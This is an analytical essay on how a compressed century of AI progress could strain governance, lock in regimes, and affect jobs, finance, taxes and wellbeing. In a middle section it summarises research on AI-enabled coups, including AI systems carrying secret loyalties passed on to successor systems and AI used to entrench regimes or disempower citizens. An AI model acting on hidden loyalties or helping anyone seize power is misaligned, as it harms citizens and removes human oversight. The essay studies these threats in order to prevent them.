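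The argument still supports letting an executive act first in a narrow set of emergencies, provided someone else soon decides whether the action stands. Under Britain's public health law, ministers can impose urgent restrictions at once, but these lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within 28 days, not counting recesses. Ministers imposed the first Covid lockdown in England on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate those rules until 4 May. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, those 39 days would bring roughly as much change as a year does today, so a similar rule for AI would need a shorter limit that keeps running during recesses.

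## Which hurried decisions could not be undone?

Time limits on emergency powers work only if a later parliament can reverse what an earlier one allowed. Most decisions made in a compressed century could be reversed, though with some losses. A few might last for centuries because they removed the people, rivals or procedures that could have reversed them.

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to change and lasts very long. Many old laws and customs have lasted without being locked in, because nobody has tried hard to replace them. Lock-in is also stronger than path dependence, in which early choices shape later ones. For example, most of the world's railways use a track width that comes from English colliery wagonways, but track widths can be changed. In 1886 railway companies in the American South changed the width of more than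 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.) In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill accepts this definition of lock-in but sees no sharp line between it and very strong path dependence. His personal estimate is that the variance in how good the long-run future might be will fall by about a third this century, which implies that most of the uncertainty would remain.

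### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, helped explain why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest's species might be worth. It can keep the forest now and still clear it later, but it could not bring back a cleared forest.

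Suppose an irreversible choice either gains 100 or loses 80, with equal probability. Making the choice now is worth 10 on average. If waiting would reveal the outcome, the decision-maker could go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 50 on average, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better if that loss is less than 40.

Waiting has value only if people can learn something in the meantime. If it gave the right answer only three times out of four, it would be worth 27.5 before costs, and a delay costing more than 17.5 would not be worthwhile.

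A pause gives up more when progress is fast, so whether to wait can depend on the pace. If learning the outcome takes two years, waiting is the better choice when each year of delay gives up benefits worth 10, but not when it gives up 30 because many other inventions depend on the decision.

The calculation also requires a known number for the loss. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. The calculation handles lost flexibility well, but it can't determine whether losing a species, or a people's ability to govern themselves, should count as 80 or 8,000.

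### Why rivals would hurry anyway

Now suppose two rivals face this choice. In the good case, a rival who acts alone gets the whole 100, and if both act they share it. In the bad case, both lose 80 if either acts, as might happen with an AI that nobody could control. If both wait, they learn which case they are in and go ahead together only if it is the good one. The table shows the average result for one rival, ignoring other downsides of delay.

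| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 25 | −40 |
| Rush | 10 | −15 |

Both sides do best if they both wait. But if one expects the other to rush, it should rush too, because it would suffer any disaster anyway and could win half the prize. Making the disaster a hundred times worse would not change this, since the added loss would be the same whether it rushed or waited. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and argues that even an enormous shared danger would not slow a race that had already begun.

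The left column is more hopeful because the size of the danger matters there. If the loss were below 50, rushing would be the better choice even against a patient rival, but with a loss of 80 it is not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model of two companies. Each company keeps going whatever the other does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise looks for conditions in which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve the self-interest of competing states. Tan's pessimism is justified only if nothing one side does can persuade the other to wait.

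Company leaders have described the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that trust each other to be rational, and see at once when the other stops, will both stop before the danger grows past a certain point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, each may keep racing until there is a disaster. Enough distrust makes that outcome certain. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that a company has more reason to break an agreement if it can build a long lead with unreleased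 models before its rival notices.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains with the losers. In the example, a side guaranteed half the prize if it waited would gain nothing by rushing. Liability is a less convincing remedy for the worst outcomes, because no court could collect damages after human extinction.

### Too early to know, too late to change

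Waiting also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it.

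For example, chemists developed CFCs around 1930 as safe fluids for refrigerators, and others did not warn until 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, when substitutes were within reach. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options available so that nobody depends on one. He also favoured systems made of many small units, because a mistake in one unit is easier to correct.

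Faster invention would not speed up every part of Collingridge's dilemma. CFCs take years to drift up to the ozone layer, however quickly chemists work. People also take time to become dependent on a technology, so some choices would stay open for longer. The worst case is that AI systems, which need no time to form habits, adopt a technology and build on it before its effects on people become clear. For instance, a ministry that let one company's AI run all its records might find within months that no other system could work with them.

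### How AI could make a choice last

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens' resistance and the passive behaviour of soldiers and police. Attempts to seize power have usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them may hesitate.

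In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which might pass it on to the systems they help to develop.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, carry out cyberattacks or design weapons.

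Haste could cause the first without anyone planning a coup. An army that automated quickly might simply instruct its machines to obey the chain of command, which would give whoever was at the top control of all of them. Davidson and colleagues want rules against AI systems that help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems.

Most dictators have lost power or died within a few decades, so a successful coup does not by itself amount to lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could preserve a regime's aims for far longer. In their scenario, a dominant government trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and gives it authority over the AI systems that run the police and army. The government keeps copies in many places so that no single accident can destroy the AI. From time to time it reloads the original and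 asks it whether the systems then in power still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions or even trillions of years.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a more detailed argument, but it assumes that developers can align AI reliably. Without reliable alignment, a government could not use AI to preserve its chosen values, though it might entrench a mistake. Even a government that preserved its constitution perfectly would have to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined.

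Mass surveillance would also protect such a regime, but its rulers might not need it if they could choose what AIs, and eventually children, want. Forethought warns that most of the population might sincerely support a future dictator because the regime had designed them to.

Two countries could also use AI to make a treaty binding. Each would have to prove to the other that all its military and police AIs would obey the treaty, which nobody can do yet. Such a treaty could end an arms race, but it could also make an unfair settlement permanent. A treaty that expired after 20 years would keep much of the benefit with less danger.

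### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending and workers receive about 60% of the income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives these people some influence between elections. If AI did most of the work and staffed the police, and its owners paid most of the taxes, citizens could keep their votes but lose most of their influence.

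Each step in handing work over to AI would look sensible, because a company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a ministry that automated would save money. Most steps would be reversible at first, since a company could rehire its clerks. But rehiring would become harder as young people stopped training for jobs they expected AI to take. Rapid growth could hide how hard the steps had become to reverse.

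Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and has stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was already strong. This suggests institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But the comparison is incomplete because, unlike Norway, a fully automated state would not need workers or soldiers.

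Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People would see what was happening, organise and fight back, so events might branch or reverse. This is a serious objection to the claim that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it would be hard to stop at a late stage. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part, and in a compressed century that period could be short.

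### Would it really be permanent?

Past regimes have ended in several ways, and AI would not prevent all of them.

| What ended or changed the regime | Example | Could AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | Largely, because AI does not age and medicine might keep rulers alive |
| Defection | Romania's army turned against Ceaușescu in 1989 | Largely, except among the few people who control the AI |
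| Rivalry | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | Only if one state dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack |
| Shocks | Suharto resigned in 1998 during Indonesia's financial crisis | Partly, through better forecasts and planning |
| A change of mind | Taiwan's president ended 38 years of martial law in 1987 | Only if rulers fix their own values or hand control to an AI that never changes |

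The argument that a regime could become permanent is strongest on succession and defection, which have ended many regimes. It is weakest on rivalry between countries, because a dictator with a loyal robot army would still have to fear another country with a better one. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead. If several countries instead stayed close in power, none could be sure of keeping its system unless defence became so easy that each could hold what it had, including any claims in space.

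Shocks would probably be most common during the fast decade, when new weapons and ideas kept arriving. MacAskill thinks shocks would become rarer as inventors ran out of important things to discover, but a regime would have to survive until then. An automated army would also have a new weakness, because a single flaw could disable every soldier at once.

MacAskill argues that rulers need not secure permanent power immediately. They could use ten safe years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one stage to the next. If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in every stage, its chance of surviving would drop below half after seven stages, or about 1,270 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting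 forever. Nobody has evidence about which pattern is more realistic, so claims that a regime could last millions of years are very uncertain, though even 1,270 years of tyranny would be a disaster.

### When waiting closes options

Refusing to commit can also be a mistake. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can mean missing an opportunity. The OECD similarly notes that waiting to act on global warming avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but allows irreversible warming.

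Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and has an even chance of preventing a loss of 80. Adopting it now is worth 30 on average. If the government waits to learn whether the safeguard is needed and loses the chance to adopt it, the safeguard is worth nothing. A rule that military AI must refuse to help with a coup is probably a safeguard that can be lost by waiting. Legislators can impose it while the army still consists mostly of people, but perhaps nobody could force it on a leader who already commands loyal machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument about agreements to share power, which have to be made before anyone knows who will win.

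A commitment can also protect later choices. By 1959, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. That year, twelve governments signed a treaty that banned military bases and new claims there, without recognising or cancelling the existing claims. A later agreement banned mining but lets any voting member of the treaty request a review from 2048.

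## How fast can workers, firms and markets adjust?

Losing a job is usually reversible, because most people who lose one eventually find another. How much harm job losses do depends heavily on how many come at once. Suppose a share $s$ of workers lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of the unemployed find one. Unemployment then settles at the rate where the two flows match:

$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

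With $s$ at 1% and $f$ at 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If $s$ triples, unemployment rises to 10.7%. If $f$ also falls to 15% because more people are competing for the same openings, unemployment reaches 16.7%.

If $s$ triples for a year, an extra 24% of jobs disappear. If those extra jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, $s$ would be only 1.2% and unemployment would settle at 4.6%. The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work and people who take worse-paid jobs, and both groups have been large in past upheavals.

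### When is a slower transition worth its cost?

Slowing down a useful technology means giving up some of its benefits. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) calculates when slowing down is worthwhile. In its model, machines or imports take over certain occupations. Pay in those occupations falls while pay elsewhere rises, and workers move out at a constant rate. The paper estimates from American data that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs, such as data entry, leave them each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in those jobs after a decade.

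Lehr and Restrepo recommend slowing the use of machines that replace workers, through a temporary tax that is phased out as workers move to other occupations. A small tax supports the pay of everyone still in the occupation and does little economic harm, because firms give up only the machines that were barely worth buying. Slowing invention does more harm because it makes every machine worse, including the most valuable ones. Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower invention in either of their American cases, even without a tax.

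Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation even if the government doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers expect their income to recover, but they can't borrow enough against it, so they have to cut their spending sharply in the first years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. If the government could give these workers enough money at the right time, it would not need to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that if it can't, the half-life of the transition should be 22 years instead of 16.

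| Change | Best temporary tax | When it fades | Effect on displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs (Lehr and Restrepo) | 7.5% to 10% for ten years | To 1% by 2020 at the earliest | Turns a loss of 1% to 3% into a gain of up to 1% |
| Chinese imports (Lehr and Restrepo) | 5% to 10% for about ten years | To 1% by 2005 at the earliest | Cuts a loss of 9.5% to 12% to under 9% |
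| Automation since 1980 (Beraja and Zorzi) | 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | To about zero by year 25 | Makes them 0.8% better off |

In Beraja and Zorzi's calculation, the overall gain to society is only 0.2%, because other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. But these figures describe changes that took decades, and it is unclear what the best tax would be if the same change took two or three years. Lehr and Restrepo's third case offers a hint, since Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. A cut that fast would have been justified only if about 20% of the affected workers could change jobs each year, and the actual figure was about 3%.

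Both models also assume that displaced workers can find other work. If AI could do nearly every job, a temporary tax would only postpone the losses, and lasting redistribution would matter much more.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another argument for a tax. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce sales. If ten similar firms share a market, a firm that lays people off loses only a tenth of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. All ten therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, and a tax equal to the rivals' share of the loss would correct this. The argument is stronger for a single town than for a whole country, because owners spend some of their extra profits and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand falls.

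### Newcomers and incumbents

Early industrial Britain is the usual example of workers waiting a long time to share in the gains from rising productivity. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, with no growth between 1800 and 1830. Wages then grew faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

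Newer data suggest a smaller gap between output and wage growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. Labour's share of national income hardly changed, and the share going to profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners. On this account, wages grew slowly because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, while the population was growing quickly. If so, the period is weak evidence of how rapid technological change affects workers in general. It still shows how badly particular trades can suffer, since power looms displaced several hundred thousand handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

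The effects of automation are easier to isolate for telephone operators, because the new machines did one job and arrived in each city on a known date. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the period from 1920 to 1940, when the American telephone company AT&T introduced automatic switching city by city. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Later groups of young women were still as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

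The recovery for young women was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand.

Imports from China had a similar effect on American factory towns after 2000. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that few moved away. Economists had expected workers to spread the losses by moving to other industries or regions. After 2010 the affected places more than regained the jobs they had lost, mostly in lower-paid services such as shops, restaurants and care. But almost all of this recovery, the study found, came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. The former factory workers on average did not recover. An earlier study that Lehr and Restrepo cite estimated that a typical worker in an exposed industry lost a total of half a year's earnings between 1992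 and 2007.

In both American cases, employment recovered largely because new workers took new kinds of jobs. That takes time, because only a small share of workers retire each year and make room for newcomers. If a century of progress were compressed into a few years, far fewer newcomers would enter the workforce for each change in technology, and many more people would be in the position of the operators and factory workers.

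### Work and hiring in 2026

Many people now use AI at work, but most do not use it every day. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

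Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 such layoffs since May 2023. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so this is a tiny share of all layoffs, and some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also counted 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Those jobs do not offset the layoffs, because a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician quickly, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished.

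Goldman's analysts describe a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). Such a market can look healthier than it is. If $s$ and $f$ both halve in the unemployment formula, unemployment stays at 3.8%, but the average job search lengthens from four months to eight. There are already signs of longer searches. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finding a job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most.

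For young people, the problem is getting hired at all. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and the gap was concentrated in work where AI replaces human tasks instead of assisting with them.

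*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022 employment has fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by 10% in the less exposed ones, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of the more exposed jobs disappeared. The paper also notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the effect is weaker in national surveys.

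Other studies find no clear effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were searching for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

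The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of programmers but is not unemployed. The young women who became typists instead of telephone operators would have produced the same pattern. Neither result shows whether the new jobs are as good as the ones young people used to get.

Students are already changing their plans. Undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, and graduate enrolment has fallen by 27% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). New workers normally adjust by changing what they study, but this relies on students guessing what employers will want in four years. In a compressed century they would have little chance of guessing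 right, so choosing a degree for a particular job would make little sense.

### Prices, debt and obsolete machines

Investors have to guess even further ahead. A share is worth the profits that a company will pay out over its life, and in a compressed century that life could be short. If a company pays a dividend $D$ that grows at rate $g$, investors want a return of $r$, and each year brings a chance $h$ that some invention makes the company worthless, a fair price is about

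$$P = \frac{D}{r + h - g}$$

With $r$ at 8%, $g$ at 4% and $h$ at 2%, the share is worth about 17 times its dividend. Raising $h$ to 10% cuts that to about 7 times. Two sensible investors could easily disagree by that much about a risk with no precedent, and one surprising announcement could move the market from one estimate to the other.

Large losses would be normal even if prices were right. An AI company with a 10% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless has a fair value of $100 billion, even though its shareholders will most likely lose everything.

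Whether such losses spread depends largely on who borrowed. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. When house prices fell a few years later, heavily indebted households and banks bore the losses, and unemployment reached 10%.

Fast progress makes borrowing for equipment riskier. A company might borrow $80 million to build a data centre, planning to repay $8 million a year for ten years. If better chips make the building's equipment worthless after three years, the company still owes $56 million and has nothing to earn it with. Economists call such assets stranded. Bankruptcy courts can also be slow. Winding up the American brokerage of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, took 14 years. If a century of progress took only a few years, a bankrupt company's machines could become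 worthless before a judge decided who owned them.

AI companies and their suppliers now borrow heavily. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

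The Bank also thought share prices looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and said they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. A financial crisis could therefore occur if AI progresses too slowly for borrowers to repay the debt, or so fast that this year's data centres become obsolete before they have paid for themselves. Regulators can prepare for either by making sure banks have enough capital to absorb the losses and by finding out who has lent to whom.

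### Taxes and income support

Governments would need money to help displaced workers at a time when their usual source of revenue might be shrinking. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and are taxed at 30%, while owners of capital receive 40% and are taxed at 15%. Tax revenue is then 24% of national income. If labour's share falls to 40%, revenue falls to 21%, and national income has to grow by about 14% to bring in the same amount.

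A real century of progress would raise income by far more than that, so governments could eventually be much richer. The danger is that wages could fall in the early years, before output has grown much, and that governments may be unable to tax the profits. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research on why corporate income tax may fail to do so. Companies can move profits and patents to countries with low taxes, so governments may need to tax activity within the country or unusually high profits.

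In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the US taxes labour too heavily compared with capital, which encourages firms to automate even when machines are barely better than people. They estimate that taxing both at the best rates would raise employment by about 4%. Ending that bias seems a sensible first step, because it is worth doing even if AI progress is slow.

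Economists disagree about when to tax capital more. Lehr and Restrepo would tax automation early and then phase the tax out. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about capital in general. In its model, workers would choose to tax capital more than labour in the long run to pay for a partial basic income, but would want lower capital taxes and smaller payments during the transition. That timing makes workers only 0.7% better off, though, so it is a weak reason to withhold help from people who have just lost their jobs. One sign to watch for is office workers starting to consider switching to manual jobs, which is when taxing AI becomes worthwhile in the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026).

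Income support can arrive quickly when governments keep it simple. In 2020 the first American pandemic payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed. Unemployment benefits were harder to adjust. Congress added a flat $600 a week partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a different amount for each person. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work.

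Benefits also need to last long enough. Most American states pay them for up to 26 weeks. If 25% of the unemployed find work each month, about 18% of those who lose their jobs are still looking after six months. If only 15% do, the share is about 38%. *The AI Layoff Trap* notes that more generous support can weaken the incentive to retrain, but that matters less when there are few jobs to train for.

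Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a wage supplement worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker would help as much as their automation tax. Paying that to one in 11 American workers would cost roughly $290 billion in total, a large but manageable sum equal to about 1% of a year's national output. The supplement would not fully compensate anyone whose career had ended.

### Will slow adoption protect workers?

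All of this could happen gradually if firms take decades to reorganise around AI, as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to automate its switchboards, as Feigenbaum and Gross recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T had to adapt both the business and the machines before it could replace the operators. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. In AI research too, Cunningham and colleagues write, people may keep doing work that AI could do just as cheaply, because of regulation or slow adoption. They add that AI might improve mainly at AI research, which would do little to automate most firms' work.

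But AT&T dominated its industry and could take its time. A firm with stronger rivals has to keep up with the fastest of them. New companies may be the bigger threat, because they can organise around AI from the start instead of rebuilding old departments. In the past, a successful newcomer had to hire and train managers before it could grow, which gave older firms years to respond. A company run mostly by AI could copy its managers as fast as it could pay for computing power.

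This is plausible for software, advertising or bookkeeping, where customers can switch suppliers quickly, but less so for hospitals, power companies and builders, which need licences, equipment and public trust. There is little evidence yet on how companies run by AI would perform, and the flat profit figures suggest that most existing firms face little pressure from them. Slow adoption will therefore probably protect some workers for many years and others hardly at all.

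Slow adoption can also end suddenly. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists estimate AI could displace that share of workers and find that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In the simple formula, those losses would raise unemployment from 3.8% to only 4.1% if spread over ten years, but to about 6.6% if they all came in one year. If that year fell in a recession, with only 15% of the unemployed finding work each month, unemployment would reach about 10.5%. Firms that waited for a recession to automate would lay people off when other employers were least likely to hire them.

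## How would people react to constant upheaval?

The best-known theory of what rapid change does to people is "future shock", the American writer Alvin Toffler's term for the stress and disorientation caused by "too much change in too short a time". In *Future Shock* (1970), he called it a real sickness and argued that the speed of change matters separately from its direction. A list of life events, such as losing a job, became central evidence for the theory. Researchers have used the list since 1967 to estimate how likely someone is to fall ill. If Toffler was right, a century of inventions arriving in a decade could make people ill even when the inventions are welcome.

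### Does change itself make people ill?

The psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe asked people how much readjustment each of 42 events would require, compared with getting married. Johnson and Sarason (1978) describe the scoring in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*. Marriage counts for 50 points, the death of a spouse for 100, pregnancy for 40 and a minor offence for 11. A person's score is the total points for events in the recent past, usually a year.

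Toffler's most impressive example came from the US Navy. In 1967 Rahe and Ransom Arthur gave a questionnaire of this kind to about 3,000 men on three cruisers, then checked the ships' medical records after six months at sea. The 10% of men who had gone through the most change in the previous year had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who had gone through the least.

But the scoring treats good and bad changes alike. A newlywed who is expecting a baby and has been fined for speeding scores 101, one point more than someone whose spouse has just died. When later researchers counted good and bad events separately, only the bad ones were associated with depression, anxiety and similar problems. Cohen, Murphy and Prather (2019), in *Ten Surprising Facts About Stressful Life Events and Disease Risk*, reviewed decades of such work and likewise concluded that happy events do not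 help predict illness.

Even for bad events, the scale predicts health and distress only weakly. Johnson and Sarason report that its correlation with them is usually between 0.2 and 0.3, so it accounts for 4% to 9% of the differences between people. Illness may also cause some of the events, since as many as 29 of the 42, such as sleeping badly, could be symptoms of an illness that has already begun. Rahe and Arthur (1976), in *Life Change and Illness Studies*, acknowledge that in early studies about 30% of people with very high scores stayed well for the following year. Researchers still use the scale widely, and more than 6,000 publications cite it, according to *The social readjustment rating scale*, a proposal to update it.

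This weakens Toffler's theory, because it suggests that change mostly doesn't harm people unless it involves loss or threat. His argument about overload is stronger. He cites experiments in which people sorted signals or solved puzzles at increasing speed, and for every task there was a pace above which they failed. Most citizens can avoid reaching that limit by ignoring most inventions, but an official who has to rule on each one doesn't have that option.

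### Adapting when change does not stop

People cope with misfortune better than they expect to. In a study that Cohen and colleagues cite, 68% of older adults who had lost a husband or wife showed little or no depression over six years, and 13% became depressed after the loss. *Future Shock Revisited*, a futurist's 2015 piece in APF Compass, also argues that people are more adaptable than Toffler forecast.

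Unemployment is an exception. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in 2004 that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their earlier life satisfaction, even after finding new work. Those who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the second time. In a compressed century, many people might have to change occupation repeatedly, and if experience doesn't make this easier, each change could hurt as much as the first.

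Adaptation also takes time. Suppose each setback lowers someone's life satisfaction by one point out of ten, and half of the remaining loss wears off every year. With one setback a decade, the average loss is about 0.14 points. With one a year, it is about 1.4 points, even though the person recovers from each setback just as quickly. That loss is larger than the fall in life satisfaction Russians reported in the early 1990s.

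The calculation assumes that the effects of setbacks add up, but they may not. Studies based on detailed interviews suggest that one severe event raises the risk of illness about as much as several do. Predictability also matters. In laboratory experiments, people got used to disturbances that were continuous or came on a regular schedule, but seemed unable to get used to random ones. A worker who knows that a job will end in two years is therefore probably better off than one who could lose it any week. A government could give that kind of notice even if it could not slow the technology.

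Work also gives people a routine and a reason to get up. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, sociologists led by Paul Lazarsfeld and Marie Jahoda found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more free time and the library had stopped charging. Political clubs also lost members. But the villagers were very poor, so the study cannot show what idleness would do to people with a comfortable income.

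Evidence on automation and health is thin. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* links the spread of robots to slightly worse physical and mental health among factory workers. People in other jobs also reported declining health, but did better on the study's measures of chronic disease and mental health.

### Worry and trust

Americans have become more worried about AI, but most of the increase came early. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. It was still 50% in 2025, although the models had improved enormously in those two years, so worry evidently does not always rise as the technology improves.

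Trust in AI varies between countries. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that about three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in rich ones. Both groups were using similar products, so the difference must come largely from what people expect AI to do for them and how much they trust the companies and governments in charge of it.

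People feared losing work to machines long before chatbots. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* reports European survey data, published in 2020, in which roughly three-quarters of people in every age group and 87.5% of the least educated thought robots would take people's jobs. Unemployment in the European Union then fell to a record low of about 6%. Such answers are good evidence of how people feel, but they don't reliably predict what will happen to them.

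In July 2025, the *Elon University Poll* asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. They were considerably more pessimistic than experts about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. The university then asked experts how well people would adjust. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 82% of these experts expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. Asked how resilient most people would be, 10% said very, 43% somewhat, 36% only a little and 9% not at all.

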